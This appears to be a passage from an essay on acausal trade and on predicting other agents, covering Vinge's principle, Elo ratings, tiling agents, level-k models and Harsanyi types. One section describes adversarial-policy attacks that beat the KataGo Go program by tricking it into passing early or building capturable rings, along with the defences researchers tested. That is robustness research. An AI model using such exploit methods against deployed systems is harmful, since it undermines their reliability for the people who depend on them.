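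An obvious objection is that nobody can tell whether a large, opaque agent on the other side of the universe follows the contract. It might contribute nothing while others waste resources on it. In ordinary dealings, each side can check the other before going further, but here they cannot. The critic who raised this objection suggested looking for agents that were once small enough to understand and made visible commitments before they grew, but this only works for agents that could be observed at some point.

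The proponent replied that the contract itself has to work out who follows it. An agent only has to follow the contract, and knowledge about other followers is useful only if the contract can take it into account. The contract doesn't have to determine whether any particular agent is a follower, as long as it has a good estimate of how common followers are. The critic gave the case of a predictor in an unreachable region that gives a million dollars to charity if a person here burns a thousand, and asked what the contract was. The proponent answered that the shared fact about the predictor serves as the contract, but admitted that talking about contracts doesn't help much in such a simple case.

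The reply is right that the contract can work with a proportion instead of a judgment about each agent. Suppose a counterpart follows the contract with probability q and otherwise defects. Each follower's expected payoff is 3q − 1 if the contract recommends cooperation and 0 if it recommends defection. The contract should therefore recommend cooperation when q is above 1/3, which doesn't require detailed knowledge of any agent.

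However, the reply gives no source for q, and two planets that have never observed any follower but themselves have little basis for estimating it. The reply also assumes that the agent has already decided to follow. An agent that ignores the contract while others follow it gets 3q, which is 1 more than a follower gets. The proponent holds that agents should commit to a contract before they know what it will recommend, so that they can't follow only the recommendations they like. But each agent still has to decide whether to commit, and the contract can't make that decision for it. To prefer committing, the agent needs a reason to think that its own commitment raises the probability of its counterpart's, by more than 1/3 in this game. This is the original question about Δ, with "commit to the contract" in place of "cooperate".

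## Predicting from aims and ability: what a stronger agent will achieve

If the forest-lovers know nothing about how the music-lovers make decisions, they have nothing to base a proof on, but they may still have a fair idea of what the music-lovers want and how capable they are. Someone who barely knows the rules of chess can use the same kind of knowledge to predict who will probably win a game, without being able to predict a grandmaster's next move.

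### Vinge's principle

The online encyclopedia Arbital's entry *Vinge's Principle* explains the idea with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves, so a weaker player can't know this. The principle extends the argument to any activity too complicated for perfect play, where a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who ran into the problem when he tried to write about minds greater than his own.

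A reader of the entry objected that a person could predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through its program by hand. That is true, but it amounts to full simulation, and the reader acknowledged that it would take far too long. Someone who finished the calculation could play as well as Deep Blue, but not within the time limit of a game. The principle therefore applies to agents who lack the resources to run the other agent's computation.

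Very simple activities are also an exception. Adults who know noughts and crosses can predict that a superintelligent player won't lose, and often which square it will take, because they already know the best moves.

### Uncertain moves, predictable results

As a chess program gets stronger, an onlooker becomes less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. An entry on LessWrong, a discussion site, separates these two kinds of uncertainty with a thought experiment. Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and an onlooker with no idea which it will choose gives each a probability of 5%. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. At every turn, the onlooker makes the same forecast of the next move for both players, but still expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

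If Deep Blue makes a surprising move, the onlooker concludes that it found something good that they had missed, but if RandomBlue makes the same move, they conclude that the random choice happened to land on a bad one. The onlooker can expect different results from the same move forecasts only because they can't work out everything those forecasts imply. With unlimited computing power, they could trace every possible game, and identical move forecasts would have to give identical forecasts of the result. Without it, they can predict the result better from the short description "tries to win and is much stronger than its opponent" than from a list of move probabilities.

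The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a general account of such predictions in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Predicting a chess computer's moves from the physics of its circuits or the design of its program is usually impractical. Dennett's third method treats the computer as a rational agent. The predictor works out what it should believe, given its situation, and what it should want, given its purpose, then expects it to do what best serves those wants. The predictor can identify the computer's next move if only one legal move avoids checkmate, but may be able to predict only the result if there are many good moves.

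An observer can sometimes judge an agent's ability without knowing its aims. One example from LessWrong is an alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. An engineer could see that it moves energy efficiently and infer that its builders were very capable, without knowing what they wanted the energy for.

Chess ratings turn ability into a number. Under the formula named after Arpad Elo, a player whose rating is d points above the opponent's has an expected score of

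1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With an advantage of 400 points, this is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. An advantage of 200 points gives 0.76, and one of 800 points gives 0.99. The calculation doesn't involve a single move, and it finishes at once even if both players spend the whole game trying to outguess each other.

However, the formula uses one number for each player, whoever the opponent is. If A is 400 points above B, and B 400 points above C, then A is 800 points above C and should almost never lose to C.

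### The strongest Go program loses to a weak one

Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a case where this assumption fails badly in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves using a neural network and a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits.

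A second program, the adversary, was trained solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could give KataGo's network any position and see its output, but had no direct access to its weights. When it searched ahead, it used its own network for its own moves and KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from random play and faced increasingly strong versions of KataGo.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation that went into KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from making this mistake, and repeated the attack. The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search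 and 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, against KataGo without the extra rule, it still won 72%.

Most amateurs can beat these adversaries, even though the adversaries beat KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. No set of Elo ratings can fit these results. A 95.7% win rate against KataGo would put an adversary about 540 points above it, and the amateurs who beat that adversary would have to be rated higher still.

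Wang and colleagues also compared a simple model of KataGo with a full simulation. In one test against KataGo at 8 visits, the first adversary won 15% of games when it predicted KataGo's moves from the network's output alone, and 88% when it also simulated KataGo's search. The full simulation multiplies the compute needed by the number of visits, so it was practical at 8 visits but would take thousands of times more compute than the simple model at 4,096. The simple model was still good enough for the ring attack at 4,096 visits, so a summary that fails for one purpose may work for another.

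KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions like those in the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others.

- The retrained KataGo never lost to the original adversary. After further training against the new version, the adversary's win rate went from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defence. Another adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.
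- Tseng and colleagues then put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. The final version beat all the earlier adversaries. The last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, and a newly trained one won 81% at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended program.
- They also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, a vision transformer, in case the original type was to blame. The new program played at a professional level and lost to ring attacks too.

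The defences did protect KataGo against attacks it had already faced, and they made new attacks harder when it searched a lot. But KataGo didn't learn the general lesson about rings, which Tseng and colleagues say is easy to explain to a novice. They suspect this is because it trained against a single opponent that chooses moves exactly as KataGo does.

Ratings are still useful despite these results. The adversaries could query a fixed copy of KataGo as often as they liked to search for its weak points, and KataGo will almost always beat an ordinary opponent. But the forecast that the stronger player will win depends on the new situation resembling those in which that player showed its strength.

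### Approving a successor without knowing what it will do

A forecast that is right 91% of the time isn't good enough for every purpose. Suppose an agent is about to build a more intelligent successor and must be sure that it won't do anything dangerous. The agent can't check this by working out what the successor would do in each situation. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that if the agent could do this, the successor wouldn't be any smarter than the agent.

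The agent therefore has to judge the successor in more abstract terms, which Soares and Fallenstein call Vingean reflection. Deep Blue's programmers did this informally. They couldn't foresee its moves against Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they knew it was trying to win. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares this to a driver who plans a route through a new city and trusts their future self to work out the individual steps. Standard decision theory can't represent this kind of trust, because it assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs. An agent that knows its future choices will be rational would therefore also know what they will be.

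Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that rely on proofs instead. "Tiling" refers to an agent that approves a successor much like itself, which approves another, and so on, like a repeating pattern of tiles. In outline, the agent needs an argument like this:

1. For every action, if the successor takes it, the successor has proved that it is safe.
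2. For every action, if the successor has proved that it is safe, it is safe.
3. Therefore, every action that the successor takes is safe.

This argument covers all the successor's actions without naming any. Logicians would say that the actions appear only "inside quantifiers", in phrases such as "for every action". The agent can get the first statement from the successor's code.

The second statement causes trouble if the successor uses the same axioms as the agent, because it then means that whatever those axioms prove about safety is true. By Löb's theorem, which also lets two FairBots cooperate, an agent that could prove this for every action could prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones. An agent can trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation would need weaker axioms than the last.

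Fallenstein and Soares reviewed this work in 2015. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New report* (2015), they thought real agents were unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, but considered proofs the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

Researchers found ways around the obstacle, but some of these introduced a new problem. One design trusted its future self to reach its goal, so it put the task off forever. *Vingean Reflection* (2015) describes two designs that avoid both problems and lists their remaining limitations. In one example, an agent facing a difficult decision sees an exact copy of itself take a certain action in the same situation. The agent can prove that its copy takes only provably safe actions. Taking the same action would save it a lot of work, but none of the designs could trust the copy enough to do so.

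A commenter thought agents shouldn't be able to do this. If a perfect predictor told such an agent that it was about to take some action, the agent would conclude the action must be safe and take it, whatever it was. Demski then restricted the problem to copies that had made the decision without imitating anyone. Some agent has to check whether the action is safe, just as when two players imitate each other, at least one has to start from something besides the other's choice.

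The proof-based results also covered only limited kinds of agents, such as those that accept any option above some threshold. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives preliminary results for agents that maximise expected utility. These agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action one would have wanted to commit to in advance. In the paper's best result, the agent knows that its later choice will come from the same decision rule, but not what that choice will be. Under several assumptions, it never prefers to modify itself.

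One of these assumptions is that the agent knows exactly how good its later choice will be, or overestimates it. Demski and colleagues concede that this is rather strong, and compare it to knowing the value of your next chess move before knowing the move. An Elo forecast gives only a rough average of that value. They think the assumption almost violates Vinge's principle, and they leave open how an agent with limited computing power could do without it.

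### What aims and ability say about a trade

The forest-lovers can use the same kind of forecast to estimate b, the benefit they would get if the music-lovers cooperated. They only need to estimate how much forest a civilisation of that ability could produce with the resources it set aside, not which trees it would plant or how. The estimate matters because cooperating is worthwhile only if Δ, the decision-relevant correlation, exceeds c/b. That threshold is 1/3 in the running example, but only 1/30 for a far more capable counterpart that could provide a benefit of 30 at the same cost to A.

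A large difference in ability can also prevent the trade. Suppose the forest-lovers are so much weaker that their concerts are worth only 0.5 to the music-lovers, who would have to give up 1 for the trees. The music-lovers then do better by refusing, even if Δ is 1, unless they can offer a smaller contribution.

The estimate of b may also be wrong for the same reason the forecasts about KataGo were. In acausal trade, a civilisation has to produce something it doesn't care about, and its skill at making music may be a poor guide to its skill at growing forests. If half the trees die, b falls from 3 to 1.5 and the threshold rises from 1/3 to 2/3.

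Knowing the music-lovers' aims and ability helps much less in predicting whether they will cooperate at all. The donation game has only two moves, so Vinge's principle doesn't rule out a weaker agent predicting a stronger one correctly. But "it will get what it wants" doesn't favour either move. You can predict that Deep Blue will win at chess without predicting its moves, because many sequences lead to a win, but in the donation game A has to predict the move itself.

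A stronger player can't force a result here either. B gets more than 0 only if A cooperates, and B can't make A cooperate. If B thinks that A's choice is likely to match its own, cooperating may serve its aims best. If B follows causal decision theory, it will defect, because cooperating would lower its own payoff. To work out which case applies, we need to know B's decision theory and its forecast of A, and that forecast brings back the regress.

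Ability affects how well B can predict A, but accurate predictions raise Δ only if B responds by cooperating when it expects A to cooperate. If B always defects, Δ is 0 however well it predicts A.

A very capable agent could still miss out on a trade worth 2 to each side. Someone can be excellent at engineering, chess and forestry and still agree with Lewis that a prisoner should take the thousand dollars. If "capable" includes cooperating in cases like this, then calling B capable assumes that B will cooperate.

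Demski and colleagues give an example where an agent can do badly even though it only has to coordinate with itself, and so with an agent of the same aims and ability. Someone offers an agent a choice between a red and a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it chooses green both times, $5 if it chooses red both times and nothing otherwise. A simple version of updateless decision theory, which considers one choice at a time, can choose red. If the agent thinks its other choice is green with probability q, and treats the two choices as independent, green is worth 10q and red is worth 5(1 − q), so red is better whenever q is below 1/3. An observer who knows that the agent wants money and that it calculates perfectly still can't tell whether it will end up with $10 or $5.

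Another reply is that known aims would determine the deal if both sides also followed a bargaining rule. John Nash's 1950 rule selects the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. In the donation game, full cooperation by both sides gives a product of 4, compared with 1.92 for the lopsided deal in which A cooperates 60% of the time. Two civilisations that knew each other's aims and abilities could each calculate that the rule selects full cooperation, without simulating the other.

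This would define "cooperate", which the work on FairBot didn't do, as long as both sides picked the same one of the several rules theorists have proposed. It still wouldn't give either side a reason to do its part. Once A has calculated that B owes it a forest, A is better off by 1 if it doesn't hold the concert, whether or not B plants the trees. An evidential theorist would still hold the concert only if Δ were above 1/3, and the bargaining rule doesn't ensure that it is.

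## Predicting with a limited number of reasoning steps: level-k models

Knowing what B wants and how capable it is doesn't tell A whether B will cooperate, because that also depends on what B expects A to do. Economists who study how people behave in games simplify this problem by assuming that people work through a few steps of "I think that you think" and then stop. A can then summarize B with a single number, the number of steps B takes.

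In a level-k model, a level-0 player doesn't think about the other players. Modellers usually have this player choose at random, with every option equally likely. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and picks the best reply. A level-2 player picks the best reply to level-1 players, and so on. Players above level 0 understand the rules and their own payoffs perfectly. Their only mistake is to assume that everyone else thinks exactly one step less than they do.

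A can predict the move of a level-3 counterpart, B, in three calculations. A works out the best reply to random play, then the best reply to that reply, and finally the best reply to the second reply. A doesn't need to know what B believes about A's reasoning, because a level-3 player by definition treats its counterpart as a level-2 player.

### The guessing game

The standard test of these models is a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. The game resembles a newspaper contest that John Maynard Keynes compared to the stock market in 1936. Readers picked the prettiest faces from a set of photographs and won if their picks matched the most popular ones, so they had to guess what everyone else would guess.

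With unlimited reasoning, everyone should choose 0. The average can't be above 100, so it makes no sense to guess more than 67. If everyone realises this, it makes no sense to guess more than 44, and so on down to 0. Everyone choosing 0 is also the only Nash equilibrium, the only set of choices where no player would gain by changing only their own choice.

Level-k players stop much earlier. Random guesses average 50, so a level-1 player guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player guesses two-thirds of 33.3, or 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8.

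Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, changed what players believe about each other. In their version, a player knows that the others are spread over all the lower levels, and correctly judges the proportions of those levels. The player still overlooks everyone who thinks as many steps or more. The share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!,

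where τ is the average number of steps.

With τ = 1.5, there are 1.5 times as many level-1 players as level-0 players. A level-2 player therefore thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. They expect an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guess 26.7.

| Level | Share of players (τ = 1.5) | Level-k guess | Average expected in the hierarchy model | Guess in the hierarchy model |
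|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 (on average) | none | 50 (on average) |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 50 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 40 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 35.9 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 34.3 | 22.8 |

The two models differ most for players who think a lot. A level-10 player in the first model guesses 0.9 and loses to almost anyone. In the hierarchy model, the average guess of the whole population is about 33.5, so the best guess is about 22.3, and the players who think the most guess very close to that. Thinking more therefore makes a player's picture of the others more accurate in the hierarchy model but less accurate in the first. Camerer and colleagues nevertheless say that the first model fits experimental data about as well, presumably because so few people think more than a few steps.

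### How many steps people take

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had groups of 15 to 18 people play the game for four rounds, with a prize of 20 German marks (about $13) in each. In the sessions where the target was two-thirds of the average, first-round guesses averaged 36.7. Nobody guessed 0. Almost half the guesses were close to the predictions for level 1 or level 2, and no more than 10% were at level 3 or beyond. The best guess, given what everyone else did, would have been about 25, so the level-2 players did well.

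In other sessions, Nagel changed the target to half the average. The first guesses averaged 27.1 and clustered around the new predictions of 25 for level 1 and 12.5 for level 2. This is good evidence for the model, because people who were just picking numbers they liked would have had no reason to guess differently for a different target.

Guesses fell towards 0 in later rounds, seemingly because players started from the previous round's average and not because they thought more steps ahead. When Nagel measured each guess from that average instead of from 50, two steps remained the most common depth throughout.

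Nagel's data leave some doubt about how people reached their numbers. A guess of 22 could come from a level-2 player, or from someone who rules out everything above 67, treats the remaining numbers as equally likely and takes two-thirds of their average. *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games* (Costa-Gomes and Crawford, 2006) uses games designed to separate these two methods. Each player has their own range of permitted guesses and aims for their own multiple of the other player's guess.

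Suppose A can guess from 100 to 500 and aims for 0.7 times B's guess, while B can guess from 300 to 900 and aims for 1.3 times A's guess. At level 1, A expects B to guess 600 on average, the middle of B's range, and guesses 420. At level 2, A expects B to guess 390, which is 1.3 times the middle of A's range, and guesses 273. A could instead rule out guesses above 650, which are never sensible for B because A can guess at most 500. If A treats B's remaining guesses as equally likely, A guesses 332.5.

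Costa-Gomes and Crawford had 88 students each play 16 such games without learning any results until the end. For 43 of the students, one candidate rule predicted their exact guesses in at least 7 games. Of these students, 20 matched level 1, 12 matched level 2, 3 matched level 3 and 8 matched the equilibrium. Each game allowed at least 200 guesses, so these matches are very unlikely to be luck.

The other 45 students were harder to classify. Of the 88 students, 71 had to click to reveal the ranges and targets, which gave the researchers a record of what each one looked at. The other 17 saw the numbers openly, so the researchers classified them from their guesses alone. Using the search records and a check for bad fits, they put 29 students at level 1, 14 at level 2 and 1 at level 3. They classified 10 as playing the equilibrium and none as reasoning by elimination. They couldn't classify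 33 students, more than a third of the group, so they had no reliable number to summarize how those students reasoned.

Camerer and colleagues estimated τ for 24 groups who had played guessing games. The mean estimate was 1.61 and the median 1.30, but the groups varied widely. The estimate was about 1 for chief executives, 1.6 for high school students, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. Across 60 games of other kinds, from five data sets, the median was 1.55, and their model fitted all five data sets better than Nash equilibrium did. They suggest using a τ of 1.5 to predict behaviour in new games.

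The same model can explain why people sometimes coordinate well without communicating. In one experiment, 12 players decide at the same moment whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. Entrants do well if there is enough room and badly if there isn't. The number who enter tends to be close to the number the market can hold, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman said looked "like magic". In the hierarchy model, level-2 players enter when they expect too few lower-level players to enter and stay out when they expect too many, as if they had watched the others choose first.

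Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) ran a more recent and much larger test in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*. They collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people in 2,416 games. Each game had two players with two options each, like the donation game. They trained a neural network to predict what share of people would choose each option, and scored other models on a scale where random guessing gets 0% and the network gets 100%.

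Nash equilibrium scored 22%. A level-1 model scored 82% when it also allowed for mistakes and a dislike of risk. A model that fixed everyone at level 2 but let the amount of error depend on the game reached 96%. Letting the level vary as well raised this only to 97%. Within these models, knowing which games confuse people mattered more than knowing exactly how many reasoning steps they take. Zhu and colleagues were predicting the average behaviour of a crowd, though, and a model that does this very well may still be of little use for predicting one person.

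### Where does level 0 come from?

Every prediction in these models starts from what level-0 players do, which the models don't determine and so must be assumed. Camerer and colleagues call random choice a "placeholder assumption". Its effect on the predictions ranges from negligible to decisive, depending on the game.

In the stag hunt described earlier, the prediction depends entirely on how the level-0 player, who does no reasoning, behaves. Hunting hare yields 3 for certain, and hunting stag yields 4 if the other hunter joins in and 0 otherwise. If level 0 flips a coin, hunting stag is worth 2 on average to a level-1 player, so level 1 and every higher level hunt hare. If level 0 hunts stag 80% of the time, hunting stag is worth 3.2, so level 1 and every higher level hunt stag.

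Experiments can help choose the starting point. Nagel checked whether people might start from 100 instead of 50, the average of random guesses. When the target was four-thirds of the average, starting from 100 would have led every level to guess 100, but the guesses clustered near 67 and 89, as expected if people start from 50. Random choice isn't the best starting point in every game. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) note in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* that the model's good fit in hide-and-seek games seems to depend on level 0 favouring options that stand out.

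This is a reasonable answer for people, whom researchers can test. It doesn't help the forest-lovers, who have never seen a music-lover play anything. They would have to guess both the music-lovers' level and what an unthinking music-lover does. The estimate τ = 1.5 comes from experiments on humans, so it may not apply to music-lovers.

### Does a person have a level?

If B's level is to work as a summary of B, it should carry over from one game to another. Georganas and colleagues tested this with six guessing games from Costa-Gomes and Crawford's study and four new games with the payoffs laid out in a table. A person's level was moderately stable among the new games but not among the guessing games, and they found no correlation between people's levels in the two kinds of game. Even knowing that Ann reasoned further than Bob in one kind didn't predict which of them would reason further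 in the other. Quizzes meant to measure strategic reasoning generally didn't predict people's levels either.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford gave their students much longer instructions than Georganas and colleagues did, and made them pass a test on working out best replies. Georganas and colleagues think this probably explains why their own participants followed the level-k predictions less often. But if people only reason in levels after being trained to calculate best replies, then their measured levels reflect the training as much as the person.

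A better defence is that the model can still describe a population. Camerer and colleagues' estimates of τ require the mix of levels to be fairly stable, but individuals can change level. Georganas and colleagues found an overall mix similar to that in earlier studies, although it was stable only across their new games. A's summary would then be "B comes from a population with τ around 1.5", which is much less informative than B's own level.

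Levels may also change for predictable reasons. In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2014) model players as if they keep thinking while another step seems worth the effort. The effort depends on the player's ability, and the benefit depends on the payoffs. Camerer and colleagues had earlier found that estimates of τ about doubled in games that paid four times as much, which hints at the same effect.

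In Alaoui and Penta's model, what players do also depends on how far they think their opponent has reasoned. Someone who can manage three steps will still guess 33 if they think everyone else is choosing at random, so a guess of 33 doesn't show that the player can only think one step ahead. To separate ability from beliefs, the experiment in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* varied players' beliefs about the payoffs, their opponents, and their opponents' beliefs.

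This is more realistic than giving B a fixed level, but it makes the summary harder to use. A now has to know how many steps B can reason through when the stakes are this high, and how many steps B expects A to take. That expectation may also depend on what B thinks A believes about B. The original level-k model avoids this problem by assuming what B expects of A.

### Every level above 0 defects

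In the donation game, the disputes about levels hardly matter. A player who takes the counterpart's behaviour as fixed always gets 1 more by defecting, so level 1 defects however often level 0 cooperates. Every higher level defects for the same reason, even though it faces a different mix of opponents. If level-0 players choose by coin flip and τ is 1.5, the only cooperators are half of the level-0 players, about 11% of the population.

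People don't always notice when one option is better whatever the others do. In a guessing game with two players, 0 can never lose, because two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number. Camerer and colleagues' hierarchy model with τ = 1.5 therefore predicts that at least 78% of players will choose 0, but they report far fewer. One group of 24 community college students averaged 54.2, about what random guessing would give. When Georganas and colleagues changed a guessing game so that one choice was always best, very few people picked it and behaviour barely changed.

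So the rate of cooperation in the donation game may well be higher than 11%. But if people cooperate because they have miscalculated, A's choice needn't be evidence about whether B has made the same mistake. If their errors are independent, they raise the probability that B cooperates without raising Δ.

In the model, Δ is zero by construction, because a player at level 1 or above first forms one belief about what the others will do, then uses it to value both options, as a causal decision theorist would. Such a player would have no reason to cooperate even if it knew B's level perfectly.

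An observer might still find a correlation between players' choices. Suppose τ = 1.5 and players are always matched with a partner of the same level. A player who cooperates must be at level 0, so their partner is too and cooperates half the time. The partner of a player who defects cooperates only about 6% of the time. The observer therefore finds a Δ of 0.44, well above the threshold of 1/3. But a player working out a best reply already knows they aren't at level 0, so the correlation is useless to them.

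Level-k players fail to cooperate because each one replaces its counterpart with an imaginary, simpler player and looks for the best reply to that. Since B's forecast is about an imaginary A, B's choice doesn't depend on what the real A decides. A functional decision theorist would also find no such dependence to take into account. Limited reasoning doesn't rule out cooperation by itself. Oesterheld's program also stops after a finite number of steps, but it runs the counterpart's actual program and copies its move, so two copies of it cooperate.

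Under the standard assumptions, evidential decision theory doesn't help an agent with limited reasoning do better. A level-2 evidential reasoner believes that everyone else is at level 0 or level 1. They defect because they think nobody else is doing the calculation behind their choice, so the choice isn't evidence about what anyone else will do.

The result can change if players realise that others may be at their own level. To predict another level-2 player, a level-2 player then has to know what that player predicts about level-2 players, so the regress returns within each level. Camerer and colleagues considered allowing ordinary best-responding players to realise this, but decided against it because it fitted the data worse and was harder to solve.

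An evidential reasoner could try to skip that calculation by assuming that everyone at their own level will choose as they do. If lower-level players choose independently of the reasoner, Δ equals the share of players the reasoner believes to be at the reasoner's own level. With τ = 1.5, a level-1 player who knows about level 0 and level 1 puts this share at 60%. Cooperating is then worth 1.4 and defecting 0.6, so they cooperate. A level-2 player puts it at only 31%, just below the threshold. Cooperating is then worth 1.59 and defecting 1.66, so they defect. At level 3 the share is 13%, and it keeps falling at higher levels.

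It seems odd that players should stop cooperating because they think one step further. A level-2 player could object that a level-1 player who reasons evidentially is similar enough to be grouped with level-2 players. If the level-2 player treats both levels as choosing alike, Δ rises from 0.31 to 0.72 and they should cooperate. The model doesn't determine which grouping is right, because levels specify how many steps players take, not whether their choices are evidence about each other.

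## Predicting from types: Harsanyi's model and belief hierarchies

Level-k models avoid the regress by assuming that players stop thinking after a few steps. The economist John Harsanyi instead let beliefs about beliefs go on forever and looked for a short label that could represent the whole chain.

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, uses the example of two firms that set prices without knowing each other's costs. Firm 1's best price depends on what it thinks firm 2's costs are, which Harsanyi calls a first-order expectation. But firm 2 is making the same kind of guess, so firm 1's price also depends on what it thinks firm 2 thinks firm 1's costs are, which is a second-order expectation. The third-order expectation is what firm 1 thinks firm 2 thinks firm 1 thinks about firm 2's costs, and so on without end. In a game with ten players,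 each would need 9 first-order expectations and 81 second-order ones. Harsanyi considered this infinite regress the basic reason theorists had made so little progress with such games.

Harsanyi's regress concerns what players know, while programs that simulate each other face a regress about what players do. Two such programs may never finish running, even if each has complete information about the other's payoffs and code.

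### Putting the chain into a type

Harsanyi imagined a lottery before the game that gives each player a type, which determines the player's payoffs and beliefs about the other players' types. Each player sees only its own type, but everyone knows the odds of the lottery. The lottery's only purpose is to make the players' beliefs easy to calculate, so nobody has to believe it really happened.

A type can describe what a player is able to do as well as what it wants. If the forest-lovers don't know whether the music-lovers can plant trees, they can include a music-lover type whose payoff from planting trees is so low that it never would. Harsanyi shows that we can always represent ignorance about the available moves as ignorance about payoffs in this way.

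Suppose that each planet is either keen or indifferent. A keen planet gains 3 if the other planet cooperates, as in the running example. An indifferent planet gains only 0.5, because it cares little about distant places. Cooperating costs 1 for both kinds. Both planets know the probabilities of the four combinations:

| | B is keen | B is indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| A is keen | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A is indifferent | 0.1 | 0.4 |

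The probability that A is keen is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, so if A is keen, the probability that B is also keen is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Likewise, if A is indifferent, the probability that B is also indifferent is 0.8. Each player therefore believes there is an 80% chance that the other is the same type.

The table also determines all the higher orders of belief. Suppose A is keen.

- **First order:** A thinks B is keen with probability 0.8.
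- **Second order:** A considers what B thinks about A. A keen B would give A a 0.8 probability of being keen, and an indifferent B would give it 0.2. A thinks the first case is 80% likely, so it expects B's estimate to be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average.
- **Third order:** A considers what B thinks A thinks about B. A keen B expects A's estimate that B is keen to be 0.68 on average, and an indifferent B expects 0.32. A's own average is therefore 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.608.

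At order n, the average is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6ⁿ, so the hundredth order takes no more work to compute than the third. As n grows, the average approaches 0.5, the probability that a planet is keen before anyone has seen its type.

Harsanyi wrote that in his model such sequences of expectations "will simply not arise". Strictly speaking, the sequence still exists, but A can decide using the table and its own type, without writing the sequence out.

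### Does every chain of beliefs have a type?

Beliefs that come from a table like this are consistent by construction, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Games* points out. The reverse, that every consistent chain of beliefs fits some type, is harder to show. If some chains didn't, a model built from types would leave out some counterparts A might face.

Mertens and Zamir proved in 1985 that, under certain assumptions, every consistent belief hierarchy can be represented by a type. Brandenburger and Dekel gave a more elementary construction in 1993 in *Hierarchies of beliefs and common knowledge*. They start with basic facts, such as whether each planet is keen. A first-order belief assigns probabilities to these facts. A second-order belief assigns probabilities to combinations of the facts and the other player's first-order beliefs, and each later order adds another layer. The infinite sequence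 of these beliefs is the belief hierarchy.

The first condition, coherence, is that the orders can't contradict each other. Suppose A's first-order belief gives B a 0.8 probability of being keen. A's second-order belief assigns probabilities to cases such as "B is keen and gives A a 0.8 probability of being keen". If the probabilities of the cases in which B is keen add up to only 0.7, A's hierarchy is incoherent.

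A player with a coherent hierarchy might still give some probability to B having an incoherent one, which no type could represent. The second condition therefore requires common certainty of coherence, meaning that each player is certain that the others' hierarchies are coherent, certain that the others are certain of this, and so on.

Under these conditions, a player's hierarchy is equivalent to a single probability distribution over the facts and the other players' hierarchies. This is what Harsanyi meant by a type, so a hierarchy can serve as one. The set of all such hierarchies is called the universal type space.

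The construction starts from the facts and adds one order of beliefs at a time, so a type can be defined as a belief about other types without circularity. It then uses Andrey Kolmogorov's theorem that if infinitely many layers of probabilities are consistent with each other, a single distribution fits them all.

To apply Kolmogorov's theorem, Mertens and Zamir assumed that the possible facts form a compact space. Brandenburger and Dekel assumed a complete, separable metric space, which Oyama (2015), in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge*, says is needed to apply the theorem. In such a space, there is a distance between any two possibilities, any sequence of possibilities that get arbitrarily close to one another converges to a possibility in the space, and some countable list of possibilities comes arbitrarily close to all the others. Any finite list of facts satisfies both sets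 of assumptions, as do costs or benefits that can be any number from 0 to 100, so the assumptions pose little problem for the forest-lovers.

But the assumptions can't simply be dropped. Without them, a coherent hierarchy's probabilities add up correctly over finitely many alternatives but may not over infinitely many. For example, in a lottery with one ticket for every whole number, each ticket might have probability 0 even though some ticket is certain to win. Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet constructed a coherent hierarchy that has this kind of defect and doesn't correspond to any type.

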